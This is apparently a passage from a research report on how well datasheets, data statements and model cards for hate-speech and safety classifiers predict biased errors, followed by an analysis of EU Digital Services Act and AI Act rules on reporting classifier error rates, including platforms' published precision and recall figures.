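The same card would not have helped anybody foresee errors on African American English. It covers words for sexual orientation, gender identity and race, so its results are for text about groups, regardless of who wrote it. The only information it gives about the raters is that Jigsaw crowdsourced the labels. It also includes a version of AUC but no false positive rates, so a forum's operator couldn't work out how many harmless comments a given threshold would hide.

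### An experiment with 23 engineers

Dataset documentation can prevent errors only if it changes what people do. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested this with 23 people who worked with or studied machine learning. Each received a fictional assignment from a jewellery chain that wanted to detect customers' faces and then recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. The sample training data contained 171 photographs, of which 71% showed men and 89% showed people who appeared to be white. Boyd gave 11 randomly chosen participants a datasheet and asked everyone to think aloud for about 25 minutes while planning their work.

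Seven of the 11 people with a datasheet raised an ethical problem before Boyd asked any questions, compared with four of the 12 without one. If datasheets had no effect, a study this small would still show a difference at least this large in their favour about 15% of the time. However, the timing makes a real effect more likely. Four of the seven raised their first problem while reading the datasheet. The other three did so while looking at the photographs or the assignment, and three of 11 is close to the four of 12 in the group without a datasheet.

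The result for biased data is less encouraging. The datasheet stated that the source of the photographs was heavily male and white, yet only five of the 11 people who had it brought up biased training data unprompted, compared with four of the 12 people without a datasheet.

After the exercise, Boyd interviewed the participants and eventually asked directly whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues. By the end of the interview, all but one had named at least one. The exception had a datasheet but never opened it. Asking this question directly might therefore achieve as much as a long document, although people may answer a researcher more freely than a manager with a deadline.

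Participants who noticed the imbalance also differed on how to address it. Two considered darkening photographs of light-skinned people, and others wanted to collect more photographs or give some existing ones more weight. Four considered replacing the dataset, and all four had a datasheet.

Datasheets could matter more for text than they did in this study, because people can see that a folder of faces is mostly white but can't tell from a spreadsheet of tweets who labelled them. On the other hand, the sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when participants may have been unusually alert to racial bias.

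In a later trial, reported in *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang and colleagues measured downloads instead. They added detailed cards to models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, and found a moderate effect. Developers may therefore have a selfish reason to write good cards, but a download doesn't show that anyone read the part about bias.

### Empty fields

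Most cards leave out much of what these proposals ask for. According to *ES-Trace* (2026), Liang and colleagues also analysed 32,111 model cards and found that the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact were among the least often completed. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found that about 60% covered bias and fairness, often superficially. More than 90% of the 100 included evaluation metrics, a much higher share than in the larger study, perhaps because of how the researchers chose or graded the cards.

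Dataset cards have similar problems. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined model and dataset cards on Hugging Face and concluded that they did not effectively address ethical concerns, their main goal. Some developers may have documented their models elsewhere, and the site has grown a great deal since then. But *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026), which examines machine-readable lists of what went into each model, still reports major gaps in the information about datasets, limitations and safety.

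Large AI companies have become less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 for what they disclosed about their flagship models and how they built them. The average was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. Changes to the indicators may explain part of the fall, but some companies had also stopped publishing information they used to publish. Meta, which makes Llama Guard, lost 29 points. xAI and Midjourney shared nothing about the data used to build their models, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. The index doesn't cover guard models, so it is only indirect evidence about them.

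Researchers who study hate speech detection also often leave out results by group. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review by Iftikhar and Ayyasamy of 56 studies published between 2017 and 2025. Only 20 of them (35.7%) fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely to do so as earlier ones.

Customers of commercial moderation services learn little about the models behind them. Hartmann and colleagues audited five services and listed what they could find out about each.

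| Item | Services for which the auditors found it |
|---|---|
| Version of the programming interface | 5 of 5 |
| Date of the model | 2 of 5 |
| Name or version of the model | 1 of 5 |
| Type of model | 1 of 5 |

The list has no entries for training data, raters or error rates by group. The version number, the only item available for every service, is also of little use because a company can replace the model behind an interface without changing that number. Perspective had a public model card, which Liang and colleagues list among their examples, but researchers still couldn't find out who its raters were.

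### Four records

Some records are much better than these and show how much a careful reader could have worked out in advance. The table compares the records for four datasets and models with what researchers later found. The WildGuardMix figures come from Khorramrouz and Levy.

| Record | Source | Raters | Could a reader have predicted the later finding? | Results by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
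| Waseem–Hovy tweets and Waseem's relabelled set | Search terms and the timelines of some prolific users | 1,065 crowdworkers and 16 activists | Partly: AAE was a likely weak spot, but the kind of error was unclear | None in the data statement; Davidson and colleagues tested dialect in 2019 |
| Civil Comments | Comments from online forums | Crowdworkers | Yes for text that mentions often-attacked groups | AUCs for each group mentioned, in Borkan and colleagues' paper on the data |
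| WildGuardMix | 87% synthetic, 11% real conversations with chatbots, 2% written by annotators | Language models did much of the sorting into harms | Partly: it probably contained few friendly uses of slurs | Chance and Chang tested reclaimed slurs in 2026 |
| Llama Guard | Prompts from people provoking a chatbot, with replies by a Llama model, all in English | An in-house team | Yes for reclaimed slurs, because the policy forbade statements containing slurs | Average precision for whole test sets; Chance and Chang tested Llama Guard 3 in 2026 |

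The tweet dataset has the most detailed documentation. Bender and Friedman wrote a data statement for it with information from Zeerak Waseem, one of its creators. They published it in 2018, two years after the dataset came out but a year before the studies that found the errors on African American English.

According to the data statement, most of the people who wrote the tweets probably identified as white. The tweets included mainstream American and Australian English, but the creators had no information about other varieties. Of the 16 activists who labelled some of the tweets, 15 were native speakers of Danish and only one listed English as a native language. A reader could reasonably have doubted whether these activists would understand tweets in African American English, and whether the dataset contained enough of them for a classifier to learn from.

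That reader would have correctly predicted that Davidson and colleagues' classifiers would label black-aligned tweets as sexist more often than white-aligned ones. For racism, the simple classifier and BERT erred in opposite directions after training on nearly the same tweets, so no one could have predicted both results from a description of the tweets.

An accurate entry can also mislead. The statement reports that the tweets came from more than 1,500 accounts, but a single account wrote nearly all the racist ones, so the data is less diverse than the total suggests. The form has a field for the number of speakers, but a count of tweets per speaker under each label would have been far more useful.

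The statement is more helpful about topics. According to it, about 23% of the tweets were reactions to the television show *My Kitchen Rules*, which was one of the main topics of the sexist tweets. A reader might have guessed from this that a classifier would mistake ordinary television talk for sexism. Wiegand and colleagues found a similar error with ordinary tweets about sport, a topic the statement doesn't mention.

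Civil Comments came with a better test because raters had marked the groups mentioned in many of the comments. Borkan and colleagues could therefore report results by group when they introduced the data. Developers could use those results to anticipate errors on comments about Black, gay and Jewish people, but not errors on comments written in a particular dialect.

Inan and colleagues reported Llama Guard's average precision on three sets of messages. Models with similar overall scores can treat groups very differently. If 1% of the harmless messages in a test contain reclaimed slurs, flagging all of that 1% instead of none raises a model's false positive rate by only one percentage point.

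### Why the records fell short

Sometimes nobody had published the relevant information, such as details about Perspective's raters, how few accounts had written the racist tweets, or which dialects Meta's Arabic reviewers understood. Better documentation forms would help most in these cases, and filling them in would often take little work. Jigsaw, for instance, found the imbalance around "gay" by counting words in data it already had.

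In other cases the information was available, but people didn't act on it or decided to accept the risk. Nearly half of the crowdworkers who labeled the Founta dataset were in Venezuela, and its creators could have asked how well the crowdworkers understood African American English. The word list used to filter C4 was public, and anyone who glanced at it could have seen that it would remove pages about sex education.

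Dolma's developers went further, warning about biased toxicity classifiers and testing their own on several dialects. They still used it, which may have been sensible, but the warning did not restore any harmless pages that the filter removed. Once the people in charge know about a risk, more documentation will not help unless somebody has a reason or a duty to act on it.

Even with complete documentation, a careful reader would not have predicted some errors. The reader would wrongly expect Qwen3Guard to do better in Arabic than in German based on its published language shares, and Perspective to handle "lesbian" better than "queer" based on Jigsaw's word counts. A model's errors depend on its design and earlier training as well as its examples, so the only reliable way to find them is to test the finished model on each group.

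Data statements and datasheets are seriously limited because neither includes a test of how a classifier's errors differ across groups. Model cards do, but only for groups the developer thinks to include. The sample card for Perspective appeared a few months before two teams reported the errors on African American English, and dialect wasn't among its categories.

### Telling testers where to look

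Bender and Friedman, who advocate data statements, write that these do not solve the problem of bias by themselves, and describe them as "critical enabling infrastructure". In other words, data statements mainly help people decide what to test and understand what goes wrong.

Bender and Friedman illustrate this with a hypothetical hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, that adopts an American system for spotting disease outbreaks in tweets. The system performs terribly because its language-identification component, trained on edited American and British English, discards most of the local tweets as "not English". If the system had come with data statements for each component, the hospital's staff could have spotted the mismatch and asked for a different component before relying on the system.

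In one real case, a researcher found that a sentiment classifier rated reviews of Mexican restaurants as more negative than reviews of other restaurants with similar star ratings. Knowing that the classifier's representations of words came from general web text, where "Mexican" often appears near negative words, was key to working out why. The documentation helped to explain an error that somebody had already noticed, which is easier than predicting one.

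The defence is persuasive because testers can't check everything. Fasching and Lelkes compared 125 groups in English alone, and adding dialects and other languages would make thousands of combinations. A team with money for three tests could have used the data statement for the Waseem–Hovy tweets to choose AAE, English from countries other than Australia and the United States, and posts about television. At least the AAE test would have revealed a real problem.

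But documentation can create false confidence if a company treats it as a replacement for testing. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a model card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and doubt that any standard will soon be strict enough to prevent misleading cards. They recommend combining cards with other methods, such as outside audits.

Making documentation compulsory could have drawbacks. Bender and Friedman imagine a conference that rejects papers without a complete data statement. In their scenario, researchers from less well represented regions have more papers rejected, and others stop building new datasets because it is easier to reuse an old one and copy its statement. For safety classifiers, this would favour the Twitter collections of the 2010s over new work such as AfriHate, which required recruiting and training raters. The imagined conference responds by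 offering mentors and considering looser rules.

### Privacy

The details that would help testers most can also expose the people described. The data statement for the tweets gives the ages, genders, ethnicities, native languages and social classes of the 16 activists who labeled them, but only as group totals. Even so, an acquaintance could probably identify the only South Asian or the only native Swedish speaker, and people who label racist tweets have good reason to stay anonymous.

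Bender and Friedman suggest asking raters for permission and giving ranges instead of exact values. Often a much vaguer description would be enough. For example, "Almost none of the expert raters were native speakers of English" would have conveyed the main warning about dialect without identifying anyone.

Documenting who wrote the texts is harder. Gebru and colleagues point out that finding bias often requires demographic labels, and dataset creators who scrape text from the web usually cannot obtain them or ask for the writers' consent. They could infer a writer's race from the text, but the inference is unreliable and the writer might object to it. Boyd adds that correcting an imbalance can mean collecting extra data about minorities, who then bear more of the privacy risk.

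This objection doesn't excuse a developer who publishes no error rates for text *about* groups, because a test template such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" contains no personal data. Testing for errors by dialect or by the writer's race does require information about people, but a few thousand willing participants can provide it. Sap and colleagues, for example, used tweets from survey participants who had reported their own race.

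## European Union rules on reporting classifier errors

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, requires online platforms to publish regular reports on their moderation, including how often their automated systems are wrong. Datasheets and model cards, by contrast, are voluntary, so a company can leave out error rates that reflect badly on it.

### What platforms must publish

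Article 15 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires companies to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation at least once a year. Small companies are exempt. Article 42 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report twice a year and to give these indicators "broken down by each official language of the Member States", of which there are 24.

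The DSA doesn't define "indicator of accuracy". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) provides templates for reporting three indicators: accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, and recall is one minus the false negative rate.

Platforms must report these figures separately for each classifier or other moderation system, in a machine-readable file. They must also explain in words how they calculated the figures. "Where possible", this explanation should cover how errors vary between groups such as "demographic categories". The instructions list the false positive rate among several optional measures.

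The instructions call for "accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content", but a platform can't calculate recall from removed content alone, because the harmful posts that its classifier missed are still online. To find those, the platform has to have people label a sample of the posts that stayed up. The instructions don't specify how to draw this sample or how large it should be.

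### The first harmonised reports

The largest platforms first used the templates for the second half of 2025 and had to publish the results by the end of February 2026. A platform that introduced a faulty classifier on 1 July 2025 could therefore wait up to eight months before publishing any figures on it. The second round followed in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Smaller providers report yearly, and their first full year under the templates is 2026.

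*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first round for eight platforms. The table shows the overall figures the platforms reported, except for the fifth column, which is an estimate calculated from those figures.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of harmful items | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
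| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less | 24 languages |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% | 24 languages |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% | 22 languages |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% | 7 languages |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% | By country |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% | By country |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | None possible | By country |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% | None |

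(YouTube published ranges instead of single values, and its figures here leave out advertisements. Trujillo and colleagues contradict themselves about LinkedIn, writing elsewhere that it reported by country.)

The estimates work as follows. Suppose a platform tests its classifiers on a set of items, of which a share p are harmful. With recall R, the classifiers miss p(1 − R) of all the items and catch pR. With precision P, they also wrongly flag pR(1 − P)/P. Together these make up all the mistakes, which are 1 − A if A is the accuracy. Therefore

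p = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P]

This puts the share of harmful items on Facebook at 1% or less, which is plausible for ordinary posts. At that rate, Facebook's classifiers could miss nearly half of the harmful items and their accuracy would still round to 100%. On YouTube, a system that never flagged anything would have been right 98.9% of the time, exactly as often as YouTube's own system.

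The figures for X, TikTok and Pinterest imply that most of the items tested were harmful. These platforms probably tested their classifiers on posts that software or users had already flagged. If so, X's recall of 98.7% leaves out harmful posts that neither had flagged. It then cannot be meaningfully compared with Facebook's 52%, which may be lower only because Facebook looked harder for harmful posts its classifier had missed.

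A classifier can also have high precision and recall but a high false positive rate when a test contains few harmless items. If TikTok's figures all come from the same items, its classifiers wrongly flagged at least 40% of the harmless ones. These posts were probably unusually difficult to classify, so the rate for ordinary posts is likely to be much lower, but the three figures aren't enough to calculate it.

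In *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), the European Commission welcomes the fact that people can now easily compare how many moderation decisions different platforms make. Comparing the platforms' errors will remain difficult until the Commission also standardises the test used to measure them.

### Snapchat's errors by country

Snap, which runs Snapchat, published its report on 27 February 2026 and replaced it on 1 April with the *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026). According to the report's overall figures, about 6% of the automated flags were wrong, and the systems missed about 5% of the harmful content they were tested on.

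Snap's reported accuracy of 84% is inconsistent with its precision of 94% and recall of 95%, which require an accuracy of at least about 89%. Snap may have measured accuracy on different items, or combined its classifiers' results differently for each measure.

The report gives error rates by country instead of by language because, Snap explained, it doesn't generally track the language of content, and some content has none. Country figures are a poor substitute in Belgium, where a single figure covers speakers of Dutch, French and German. They also hide errors in the languages of immigrants. Suppose that in Germany, Snapchat automatically removes 9,000 posts in German and 1,000 in Turkish, and that 2% of the German removals and 20% of the Turkish ones are mistakes. Precision would be 96.2% for the country as a whole but only 80% for posts in Turkish.

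Snap's point about content without language is reasonable, because the Commission's instructions leave a post out of the language figures if the violation is only in the images. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that this is also why Pinterest gave no breakdown. But Snapchat posts often contain captions or speech, and Snap could have people identify the language in a sample of those posts.

Facebook's and Instagram's reports are more useful because a reader can compare precision and recall in all 24 languages. But the templates have no field for the number of items tested in each language, so a reader can't tell whether a low figure for Maltese reflects a bad classifier or a small sample.

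### Missing metrics and unreliable appeals

In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Max Davy of the Oxford Internet Institute, a former trust and safety data scientist, argues that the DSA mostly requires the wrong numbers. It requires many counts of what a platform did, such as removals and appeals. Measures such as precision and recall require a person to judge whether the platform was right, and the DSA's only requirement of this kind is for indicators of accuracy. Davy calls the information platforms have published under that requirement "essentially meaningless".

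The implementing regulation's instructions name precision and recall, and most of the platforms in the table reported both, so Davy is too harsh in also writing that the regulation did not touch the definitions of the metrics. But Davy is right that the regulation lacks detail, as the platforms' incompatible figures show. The required measures also cover only automated decisions. Platforms may add information about their human reviewers' accuracy but don't have to, even though classifiers often learn from those reviewers' decisions.

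Without good measures of error, outsiders tend to rely on appeals. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled from one quarter to the next, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Davy concludes that wrongful removals probably rose somewhat, but that nobody can calculate Meta's precision from these numbers, because many people never appeal and some groups appeal more than others.

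A made-up example shows how much appeals can mislead. A platform removes 1,000 posts from each of two groups. Half of the users in group A whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, but only a tenth of those in group B do. All of these appeals succeed, and nobody else appeals.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly removed | 100 | 300 |
| Restored on appeal | 50 | 30 |
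| Precision if every mistake led to an appeal | 95% | 97% |
| True precision | 90% | 70% |

Group B is subject to three times as many mistakes but appears to be treated slightly better. This could easily happen if its members distrust the platform or struggle with the language of the appeal form.

In 2019, a group of experts commissioned by Facebook recommended that it publish precision and recall, and not rely on appeals as its only public measure of accuracy. Facebook replied, correctly, that ambiguous cases would complicate these measures, and raters' disagreements about reclaimed slurs show how serious the problem can be. But Davy points out that Facebook already used such measures internally, and a platform can report the uncertainty instead of withholding the number. If reviewers find that 80% of a sample of removals were clearly right, 10% were clearly wrong and 10% were debatable,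 precision is between 80% and 90%. Facebook and Instagram have now published single figures for their automated systems, so ambiguity evidently didn't prevent measurement.

### Groups that a language breakdown misses

A breakdown by language would have shown little about most of the errors in the earlier cases. If the 1,000 Turkish posts in the Snapchat example were German posts by gay people using reclaimed slurs, the mistakes would be just as hard to see in the figure for German. The same applies to posts in a dialect, by Black users or about disabled people. Abuse that a classifier misses can also be obscured by the average, for example if its recall is 90% in English overall but 40% for attacks on disabled people.

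The breakdown doesn't cover every large language. In *Making the Digital Service Act Work in Arabic*, Haj Taleb criticises the DSA for basing its expectations on official EU languages when some of the most disputed moderation errors occur in other languages, especially Arabic. Meta could comply fully with these rules without publishing its error rates in Palestinian Arabic.

Platforms could describe such differences in the free-text field on "demographic categories". Trujillo and colleagues mention no platform that did so, though they weren't specifically looking for it. Platforms can also easily use the words "where possible" as an excuse, since most don't record their users' race or sexuality. However, measuring errors on text about a group doesn't require such data.

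The DSA also created a public database in which platforms record the reasons for each moderation decision. The eight platforms submitted 630 million records for the second half of 2025. But the records don't include the posts, so researchers can't check whether a decision was right. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) also found that platforms don't have to record the content's language.

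Two other parts of the DSA may be more useful. The largest platforms must assess the risks of their services every year and pay for independent audits, and approved researchers can apply for internal data. A researcher could, for example, request a sample of posts that were removed and posts that were left up, and have speakers of a dialect label them. According to Davy, the published risk and audit reports have so far rarely included measures of error, and it will take time to see what the data requests produce.

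### The AI Act's rules on training data

The DSA concerns the results of moderation. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also regulates training data, but its strictest rules on data don't cover most safety classifiers.

Article 10 of the Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to track where their data came from and how it was labelled, and to look for and correct harmful biases. This would address many of the failures in the earlier cases. But a system is high-risk only if it is part of a regulated product, such as a toy, car or medical device, or has a listed purpose. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur Parl and Council*, an introduction to the Act, gives hiring, detecting exam fraud and predicting crimes as examples. The list doesn't include content moderation or checking a chatbot's conversations.

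A guard model might still fall under Article 10 as part of a larger system, such as a hiring tool or possibly a talking toy. Even then, the developer would have to show the documentation to the authorities but would not have to publish it.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to systems for the listed purposes, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products.

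The same amendment adds Article 4a, which allows developers and users of other AI systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or sexual orientation, if this is strictly necessary to detect or correct harmful bias. A platform could use such data to check whether its classifier flags gay users' posts too often. It would first have to establish that synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't work. It also couldn't share the sensitive data with anyone else, which would make an outside check harder. Article 4a explicitly creates no obligation to look for bias in these systems.

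Article 53 of the AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. This has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older ones have until 2 August 2027. A guard model that only labels text as safe or unsafe probably isn't general-purpose, though the language model it is built on usually is. For a model like Llama Guard, the summary would cover the web pages and other text used to train Llama, but probably not the labelled conversations used to train the guard model.

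Under the 2026 amendment, regulators are to look first at the DSA's risk assessments and audits when they examine AI systems built into the largest platforms. These assessments and audits mostly don't cover chatbots outside those platforms either. No stand-alone chatbot appears on the Commission's list of the largest services' transparency reports, so the developers of these chatbots can choose whether to publish their guard models' error rates.
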